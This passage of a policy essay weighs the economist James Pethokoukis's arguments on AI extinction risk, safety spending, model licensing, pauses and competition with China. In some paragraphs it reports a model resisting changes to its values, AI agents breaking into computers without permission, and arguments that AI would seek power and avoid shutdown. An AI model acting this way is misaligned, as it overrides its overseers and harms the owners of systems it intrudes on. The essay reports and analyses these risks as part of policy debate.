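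It weakens the case for spending on safety much less. Even with risk aversion of 1, Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the figure is still about 77 percent. These sacrifices are less extreme than they sound because consumption in this scenario grows by 30 percent a year, so giving up 87.5 percent of it means living at the consumption level of about seven years earlier. Pethokoukis seems to have seen the difference, since he wrote that the paper's most pragmatic use was to support some increase in safety research.

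### Whether AI would reduce other dangers

Pethokoukis also finds the paper too dismissive of dangers that exist without advanced AI. He lists climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and asteroids, and thinks AI might help with all of them.

In the April 2026 revision of the paper, Growiec and Prettner accept that such help would favour building AI under any of their assumptions, but add that AI could also make things worse, for instance by designing pathogens. They put humanity's expected survival against natural dangers at a few hundred thousand years or more, and think nuclear and biological weapons shorten it by a factor of perhaps ten to a hundred. Their most pessimistic estimate leaves a few thousand years, or a risk of around 3 percent a century. Removing all of that risk would justify accepting a 1 percent risk from AI but not a 10 percent one. They consider the AI risk far larger,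 and write that AI without guaranteed alignment would probably cut humanity's expected lifespan to decades. This estimate assumes the high p(doom) that Pethokoukis disputes.

He would do better to argue from the ordinary deaths that AI might prevent. In *AI acceleration*, a January 2025 essay in Faster, Please!, he reported an exception from Jones's earlier work: even very risk-averse people should accept more risk if AI would help them live longer. Extra consumption is worth little to people who are already rich, but a longer life has the same kind of value as the life they risk. This argument helps Pethokoukis only if AI leads to life-extending medicine, and it gives more weight to people alive now than to their descendants.

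### Whether AI can want anything

Pethokoukis cites what he calls a deeper reply from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that the fear of AI deciding to kill humanity is "a profound category error". Andreessen argued that evolution primed animals to fight for survival, but AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He said it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. Pethokoukis adds that safety researchers too often imagine that AI has human-like drives.

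Growiec and Prettner do not make that mistake, though some people may. They write repeatedly that a takeover requires only a conflict between what the system pursues and what people need, not consciousness or hostility. A chess program takes the opponent's queen without wanting to win in any sense that a person would recognise. Andreessen's remark that people control AI doesn't help either, because the dispute is about whether they can keep that control.

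James Miller, an economist at Smith College, gave Pethokoukis the general form of this answer on the *Faster, Please!* podcast in October 2025. Miller favours free markets and puts the chance of doom above 90 percent. He argued that almost any goal gives a system reason to seek power and resources and to avoid being switched off, an idea known as instrumental convergence. A system told to cure a disease, for example, will fail if somebody shuts it down halfway. Miller's other argument is awkward for Pethokoukis because it uses his own kind of economics. Miller described the danger as an enormous negative externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. An AI company collects the profit from taking a risk while everyone shares the danger, and competition makes the problem worse.

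Growiec and Prettner cite 2024 work by Greenblatt and colleagues, who observed Anthropic's model Claude resisting a change to its values. In 2026, OpenAI and METR reported repeated cases of AI agents acting against their instructions, sometimes by breaking into computers they had no permission to enter. These findings make it hard to maintain that AI has no goals in the sense that matters for safety. But breaking rules to finish a task is still far from having a lasting plan to take power. Miller's argument implies that agents will come closer to having such a plan as they become more capable, but the record so far can't show whether they will.

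### Whether faster is safer

One of Pethokoukis's replies is that slowing AI could increase the danger, an argument he took from *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, is better known for predicting human-level AI by the late 2020s.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model, the risk of catastrophe in any year depends on the level of technology, which affects, for example, how easily people can engineer viruses and how quickly they can make vaccines. Society has to pass through the dangerous levels to reach safer ones, and moving faster means spending less time at each. They set the present risk at about 0.1 percent a year. If a dangerous period lasts 100 years at that rate, the total risk is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 percent. If society gets through it in 50 years, the total is about 4.9 percent. But if moving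 faster doubles the yearly risk to 0.2 percent, the total over 50 years is again about 9.5 percent.

Another argument for speed is that poor societies accept danger in exchange for growth, while rich ones can afford to give up some consumption for safety. The risk therefore rises and later falls, following the paper's "existential risk Kuznets curve", which is named after a similar curve for pollution. In the paper's simulation, which can be read as starting in 1949, the risk peaks about a century later. Even under favourable assumptions, a sudden ten-year leap in technology today would raise the probability of long-term survival by only 0.7 percentage points, from about 65 percent.

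This simulation uses the same risk aversion, 1.5, that leads Growiec and Prettner to reject AI. The two papers differ in where the danger comes from. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result concerns the danger of living with a technology. If the danger comes from creating it, they find that the effect of speed is ambiguous. A risky experiment that would have happened in 2040 is no safer in 2030, and running several at once may be more dangerous than running them in sequence.

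Conference slides by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) set out when a person who cares only about survival should want faster AI:

- AI speeds up technology across the board.
- The danger depends mainly on the level of technology, or rises not much faster than the pace of development.
- Governments strike the best balance between consumption and safety.

The slides' example of danger from development itself is "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact", which is very close to the takeover that Miller fears. But Aschenbrenner's own main worry, as Faster, Please! reported, is that superintelligence will make new weapons cheap and widely available. That danger would last as long as the knowledge did. Pethokoukis's argument therefore answers fears of AI misuse better than fears of losing control of AI.

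The condition about governments is also hard to meet. In one example in the 2024 paper, safety measures improve at a pace that does not depend on the pace of technology. Faster technology then outruns them, which turns a future that people might survive into one that they cannot. Alignment research could be like that if it needs more years than a faster race would allow.

The paper's December 2025 revision, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), finds that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". This is an argument against halting growth, but it doesn't mean that faster growth is always safer. According to a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), the safest rate can be finite if risk grows more than proportionally with the pace of experimentation.

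Pethokoukis reported the argument fairly for most of his January essay. He included Jones's dissent and distinguished a broad slowdown from targeted regulation. But he ended by warning that "slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all", which goes further than his source. According to the slides, the result has no bearing on how strictly to regulate AI use or whether to slow particular kinds of AI development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner specifically say that their paper does not support Andreessen's apparent opposition to heavy regulation.

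### Whether warnings of doom backfire

In September 2025 Pethokoukis drew on a second paper by Growiec and Prettner to criticize how people talk about AI risk. In *The paradox of p(doom)*, he argued that loud warnings make people less willing to invest in prevention, because those who doubt they will live to enjoy the benefits see less reason to pay now. This effect depends on what people believe about the danger, whether or not they are right. He wanted warnings to come with constructive policies.

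Economists express this through the discount rate, which measures how much less a benefit is worth for each year it is delayed. At 3 percent a year, a dollar in 50 years is worth about 23 cents today. Someone who also expects a 2 percent chance of extinction each year will discount at about 5 percent and value that dollar at 9 cents. Growiec and Prettner note that the risk of one's own death weighs less than the risk of extinction, because children can survive their parents' deaths but not extinction.

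The mechanism is plausible for pensions or railways. Spending on prevention is different because a higher risk also increases the benefit of reducing it. In Jones's model, doubling the risk from 1 to 2 percent raises the best level of safety spending from 15.8 to 23.2 percent of GDP. Warnings could still backfire if they persuade people that nothing will help, but it would take surveys and experiments to find out how often that happens. Whether warnings backfire also has no bearing on whether AI will kill everyone.

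### What he concedes

Despite his objections, Pethokoukis accepts some of the case for concern, including that superintelligence could come soon. In July 2025 he discussed a report by the research organisation RAND on how AI might cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered pandemics or runaway climate engineering. He judged these routes implausible but not impossible, and wanted governments to take them seriously.

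He also thinks safety research deserves public money, perhaps on the scale of the moonshot he raised in his book. But "some" more spending could mean a few million dollars or Jones's 1 percent of GDP. Pethokoukis made a more troublesome concession in his March 2025 essay, writing that AI will "almost inevitably outpace both corporate governance and government regulation". He meant this partly as a reason not to burden a promising technology with hasty rules. Yet his own approach of proceeding carefully and adjusting along the way also depends on institutions noticing trouble in time to act.

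## Why he opposes licensing and pauses, and what he proposes instead

Pethokoukis would let outsiders inspect AI companies but not let the government decide which models they may release. He argued this in May 2026 in *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip*, when the White House was considering such a power.

The cause was Mythos, an Anthropic model with alarming cyber abilities. Anthropic had announced in April that it would not release the model to the public for now. Vice President Vance summoned the heads of the AI companies to discuss how small-town banks, hospitals and water utilities could defend themselves against such systems. The White House also asked Anthropic not to give more customers access, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. The White House seems to have feared that the model would reach the wrong hands and that Anthropic lacked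 the computing power to serve both new customers and the government. Encode, an AI policy group, reported that White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett then said on television that companies might have to prove future models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". The FDA, or Food and Drug Administration, must approve new medicines before companies can sell them in the United States.

### The case for mandatory testing

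In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory outside testing for every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The testers would look for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but only on those four grounds and with safeguards against political favouritism. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

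Amodei concedes to people like Pethokoukis that regulators often know too little to decide well, and that rules written too early tend to miss the real dangers. For that reason, Anthropic at first supported only laws that made companies disclose what they were doing. But he thinks Mythos has now shown that the dangers are real, and that biological risks may soon follow.

He takes the Federal Aviation Administration as his model, and he too has complaints about the FDA. In the same essay, he says that a drug typically spends seven to eight years in the approval process, and he asks for reforms so that medicines developed with AI can get through faster. That is longer than ChatGPT has existed, so "FDA for AI" describes the legal form of such proposals better than their likely pace. The executive order that President Trump signed shortly before Amodei's essay provides for a 30-day review period.

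### A report card instead

Pethokoukis responded "Yikes" to the idea of FDA-style approval. He would instead require labs to publish their safety practices and have independent outsiders verify them. He thought it didn't matter for public policy whether Anthropic had overstated what Mythos could do, because the model had already changed the political debate. It did change the debate, but the case for a power to block the model is much stronger if it really can cripple a water utility.

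He stops at disclosure partly because AI is a general-purpose technology and existing law already covers most of its uses. A bank that uses a model to discriminate among borrowers breaks the same law as one that does it by hand, and a court can punish it whether or not anyone approved the model. He also objects that approval protects incumbents. If getting a model approved cost $20 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of that revenue, while a start-up that had raised $20 million could not enter the market. His AEI colleague Daniel Lyons (2026) added on the same day, in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, that compulsory vetting would probably do little for security.

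The point about incumbents is a good one against licensing in general. It is weaker against Amodei's version, because a threshold based on computing power exempts most start-ups, though licensing would still burden a rival that had just reached the frontier. The point about existing law works for lending or medicine, where a victim can find whoever used the model and sue. It works badly for hacking, the danger that started the debate, because existing laws against hacking do little to protect a water utility from attackers who live abroad.

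Part of the report card already exists. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require AI companies to publish their safety plans, including their approach to catastrophic risks, as the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* explains. Pethokoukis would add verification. This puts him closer to Amodei than his title suggests, because both want outsiders to check the labs' claims. They disagree about what should happen if those outsiders find a danger. Amodei would let the government stop the release, whereas with only a report card, the public would learn of the danger and the company would decide how to respond.

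Either system needs agreed ways to measure safety, but experts have no consensus on them, according to *AI Regulation*, an essay written for the George Washington Law Review. The lack of consensus is a bigger problem for approval, because an official who relies on a bad test can keep a good product off the market.

### What a report card could not stop

A bad report hurts a company through its customers, investors and insurers. That pressure is enough when the people at risk are the product's buyers. But a hospital that suffers an AI-assisted attack may never have dealt with the lab. James Miller described this externality to Pethokoukis.

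The report may also come too late. According to the policy specialist Dave Kasten, quoted by Hashim in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Anthropic released Mythos to its own staff about a month before the US government knew of it. A licence that applied only to public release would not have covered that internal release either.

A lab also can't disclose what it doesn't know. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board. It found out only after its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. A good inspector might have found the board earlier, but a report based on OpenAI's own account of its practices would have left it out. A report card is probably enough for most AI products, but for the handful of models that resemble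 Mythos, it leaves the final judgment to a company that is racing its competitors.

The position became harder to hold politically in June, when the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic withdrew both within 90 minutes of hearing from officials. Pethokoukis wrote in Faster, Please! (*FP! Week In Review #37*) that supporters of light regulation had spent three years betting on Washington's restraint, and that an "FDA for AI" no longer seemed far-fetched. He also relayed analysts' complaints that the controls would hurt defenders more than attackers and push customers towards Chinese models that nobody can switch off.

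The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but noted in July that the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds, through a predictable process that Congress oversees. The White House was controlling models with none of those protections. If officials are going to intervene anyway, a narrow statute might leave AI companies freer than no statute would. Pethokoukis doesn't address that possibility in his case against requiring government approval.

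### From the 2023 letter to AI 2040

Unlike licensing, which would hold back particular models, some proposals would hold back the whole frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time. On 29 March 2023 more than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, called for a six-month halt to creating more powerful AI, as Kahn (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that the economist Tyler Cowen immediately opposed the idea and publicised every critic he could find. The labs carried on, and Pethokoukis has since referred to "'The Pause' vibe of early 2023" when complaining that a newer plan had revived it.

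The newer plan is AI 2040, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. A lab or country that stops alone falls behind, so the scenario's preferred course, Plan A, is a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the group's earlier scenario, AI 2027, the two countries race instead, and either an AI kills everyone with a bioweapon or a small committee ends up in control of a superintelligence.

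In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) suggested in reply that one absurd premise should discredit a whole scenario, just as jurors may disregard everything a witness says if the witness lied about one material fact. The premise he considered absurd was AI 2040's "controlled explosive growth", in which real GDP rises by 50 percent in 2032 and then by an average of 100 percent a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12 percent.

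An economy that grows by half in one year and doubles in each of the next five ends up 48 times as large. US GDP, now about $30 trillion, would exceed $1,400 trillion. At the official growth estimate of 1.8 percent a year, the same increase would take more than two centuries. About 60 percent of American adults work today. If the 12 percent is also a share of adults, four in five workers would lose their jobs and output per remaining worker would rise about 240-fold. Under the bottleneck formula implied by Jones's argument, AI would have to do more than 99 percent of all work.

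Pethokoukis thinks real-world constraints, above all politics, rule this out. He pointed out that Rhode Island had just regulated self-checkouts to protect jobs. He is surely right that voters who objected to self-checkouts would protest the loss of most jobs.

### Whether a bad forecast refutes the case for delay

The courtroom rule is about honesty, because a witness who has lied once may lie again. But a forecaster who is wrong about GDP in 2035 can still be right about whether anyone will be able to control a superintelligence.

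The case for delay doesn't depend on GDP doubling every year either. Eli Lifland (2026) set out the AI Futures Project's reasoning in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, so making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the slowdown probably requires a deal. Each of these claims is open to dispute.

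Lower growth would even make delay cheaper. If AI were about to double the economy annually, postponing it by a year would halve output in each of the years that followed. If AI adds half a percentage point to growth, as in Pethokoukis's more sober sources, a year's delay costs about half a percent of output. (Delay could also postpone new medicines, which for sick people is a far larger cost.)

His objection is stronger when applied to the politics of Plan A. An agreement that lasts until 2040 would have to survive several American presidential elections while, in the scenario, most workers were losing their jobs. The growth figures are also a reason to examine the group's other forecasts closely, including how soon it expects superintelligence.

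### The employees' letter

Later in July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Pacing means slowing how fast the best models improve without stopping AI development. Critics quickly accused the signatories of seeking to capture their regulators, being naive about China, and asking Washington to halt work that the industry could halt itself, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

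Sebastian Mallaby told Pethokoukis, in an interview in Faster, Please!, that AI progress would hardly slow if Demis Hassabis closed Google DeepMind tomorrow, because so many other labs are doing the same work. Mallaby would probably prefer that AI start building its own successors in ten years rather than three or four, so that society has time to adapt. Pethokoukis did not reject this. He recalled asking the economist David Autor about the rise in Chinese imports that put many Americans out of work, and Autor's answer that a slower opening to trade might have given workers time to adjust. Pethokoukis doubted only that anyone could arrange a similar slowdown for AI.

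The same doubt runs through his response to the letter. In *FP! Week In Review #43* (2026) he repeated that he favours continued progress, and gave five reasons for thinking that government would do little to delay it:

- his experience of following attempts to regulate social media
- the size of AI's potential benefits
- political polarisation
- the Trump administration's inability to carry out a major governance effort
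- competition with China

He did not expect profit-seeking companies to slow down without government involvement. Yet in the essay "Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown", he asked whether warnings from chief executives, hostility to data centres, the OpenAI break-in and further letters might together produce one. He had also noticed that forecasts on Metaculus and the prediction market Kalshi kept pushing back the arrival of human-level AI, despite frequent news of rapid progress, and he wondered whether forecasters had been expecting a deliberate slowdown all along. They might equally have decided that the remaining technical problems were harder than they had thought. He treated a slowdown only as a possibility and did not endorse one.

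### Amodei's two essays on pacing

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, as Day (2026) reported in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but objected to Amodei making the case because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf also did not think the industry should police itself. Pethokoukis shares a similar worry about incumbents, although Karpf wants more regulation.

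In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, published on 21 September, Pethokoukis (2026) attacked a more drastic idea, a permanent ban on superintelligence. He attributed it to people across the political spectrum who dislike the risk and disruption that economic dynamism brings. The abundance movement campaigns for more housing, energy and infrastructure, and he has usually counted its members as allies. Amodei is not asking for a ban, and in his sequel, published on 30 November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

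Amodei's sequel goes well beyond his June proposal. He now wants the government to be able to stop companies from training dangerous models or using them internally, as well as from releasing them. Independent evaluators would work inside the labs with roughly the same access as employees, which would help with the gap that Mythos exposed. He also suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model is allowed to help improve its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day version, and has delayed one large training run by six weeks.

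Lifland welcomed much of this but thought it was far too little. The AI Futures Project estimates that the 60-to-90-day rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The six-week delay would set progress back by two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that Amodei's kind of pacing would cost the economy little, so Pethokoukis's economic case against delay is much weaker against it than against a wait until 2040.

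### Competition with China

Pethokoukis's best argument against a long pause is competition from China. In a July 2025 newsletter essay on geopolitics and superintelligence, he wrote that the world would be far worse for human freedom, perhaps irreversibly, if China developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks. A year later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that topped a popular coding benchmark. Faster, Please! judged it about as good as the model that was Anthropic's flagship until the previous month. With so short a lead, the United States could not pause alone for long and stay ahead.

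In *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence* (May 2025), Pethokoukis argued that America should already be talking with China about what happens after AGI arrives, rather than simply racing to get there first. He drew on the history of nuclear deterrence, in which each side could understand that war would be a catastrophe and still misjudge how the other would behave. Two months later he criticized the White House's AI Action Plan for not addressing how to govern superintelligence.

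People who favour slowing down draw the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. If the United States is only months ahead, they argue, it can't win by enough to spend years on safety afterwards, so it needs an agreement. They also question whether whoever builds AGI first will control it, as Pethokoukis's argument assumes. If nobody can, the builder's nationality matters much less. Miller told him that cooperation with China was the only real way out.

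Both sides therefore want talks with Beijing, but they disagree about what America should do during them. Pethokoukis would keep building AI, while the AI Futures Project would pause research and development as soon as possible, partly to persuade China that America was serious. If China still kept racing, Lifland would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. That fallback answers the charge of naivety fairly well. But the pause would still use up part of a small lead, and America couldn't recover the lost time if China wasn't persuaded.

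### The fight over data centres

In July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on new data centres. It lasts a year and covers the very large ones. Pethokoukis expected the industry to keep building if the economics stayed strong, but more slowly and at greater cost, to the delight of Chinese AI firms and the Chinese Communist Party.

In August, Pethokoukis (2026) distinguished between two groups of data centre opponents in *AI frontier models as America's new frontier*. He argued that most people who dislike a data centre outside their town think it uses too much power, land or water, and worry less about jobs or runaway machines. Professional activists, he charged, care little about the water and use data centres as a convenient way to attack AI itself and, through it, the freedom to pursue material progress through technology.

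In June, Amodei had called the same hostility largely an outlet for wider economic anxieties about AI. He thought companies should absorb any rise in electricity prices but also offer convincing answers about jobs. If Pethokoukis is right about the neighbours, cheaper power and less water use would win most of them over, but if Amodei is right, they would go on objecting.

Some activists may well want to stop AI by any means available, but a one-year moratorium in one state is a poor way to delay superintelligence because companies can build elsewhere. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power that labs use for AI research. The cap would apply to a few companies wherever they built, and a hospital could still run its chatbot in a new data centre in New York.
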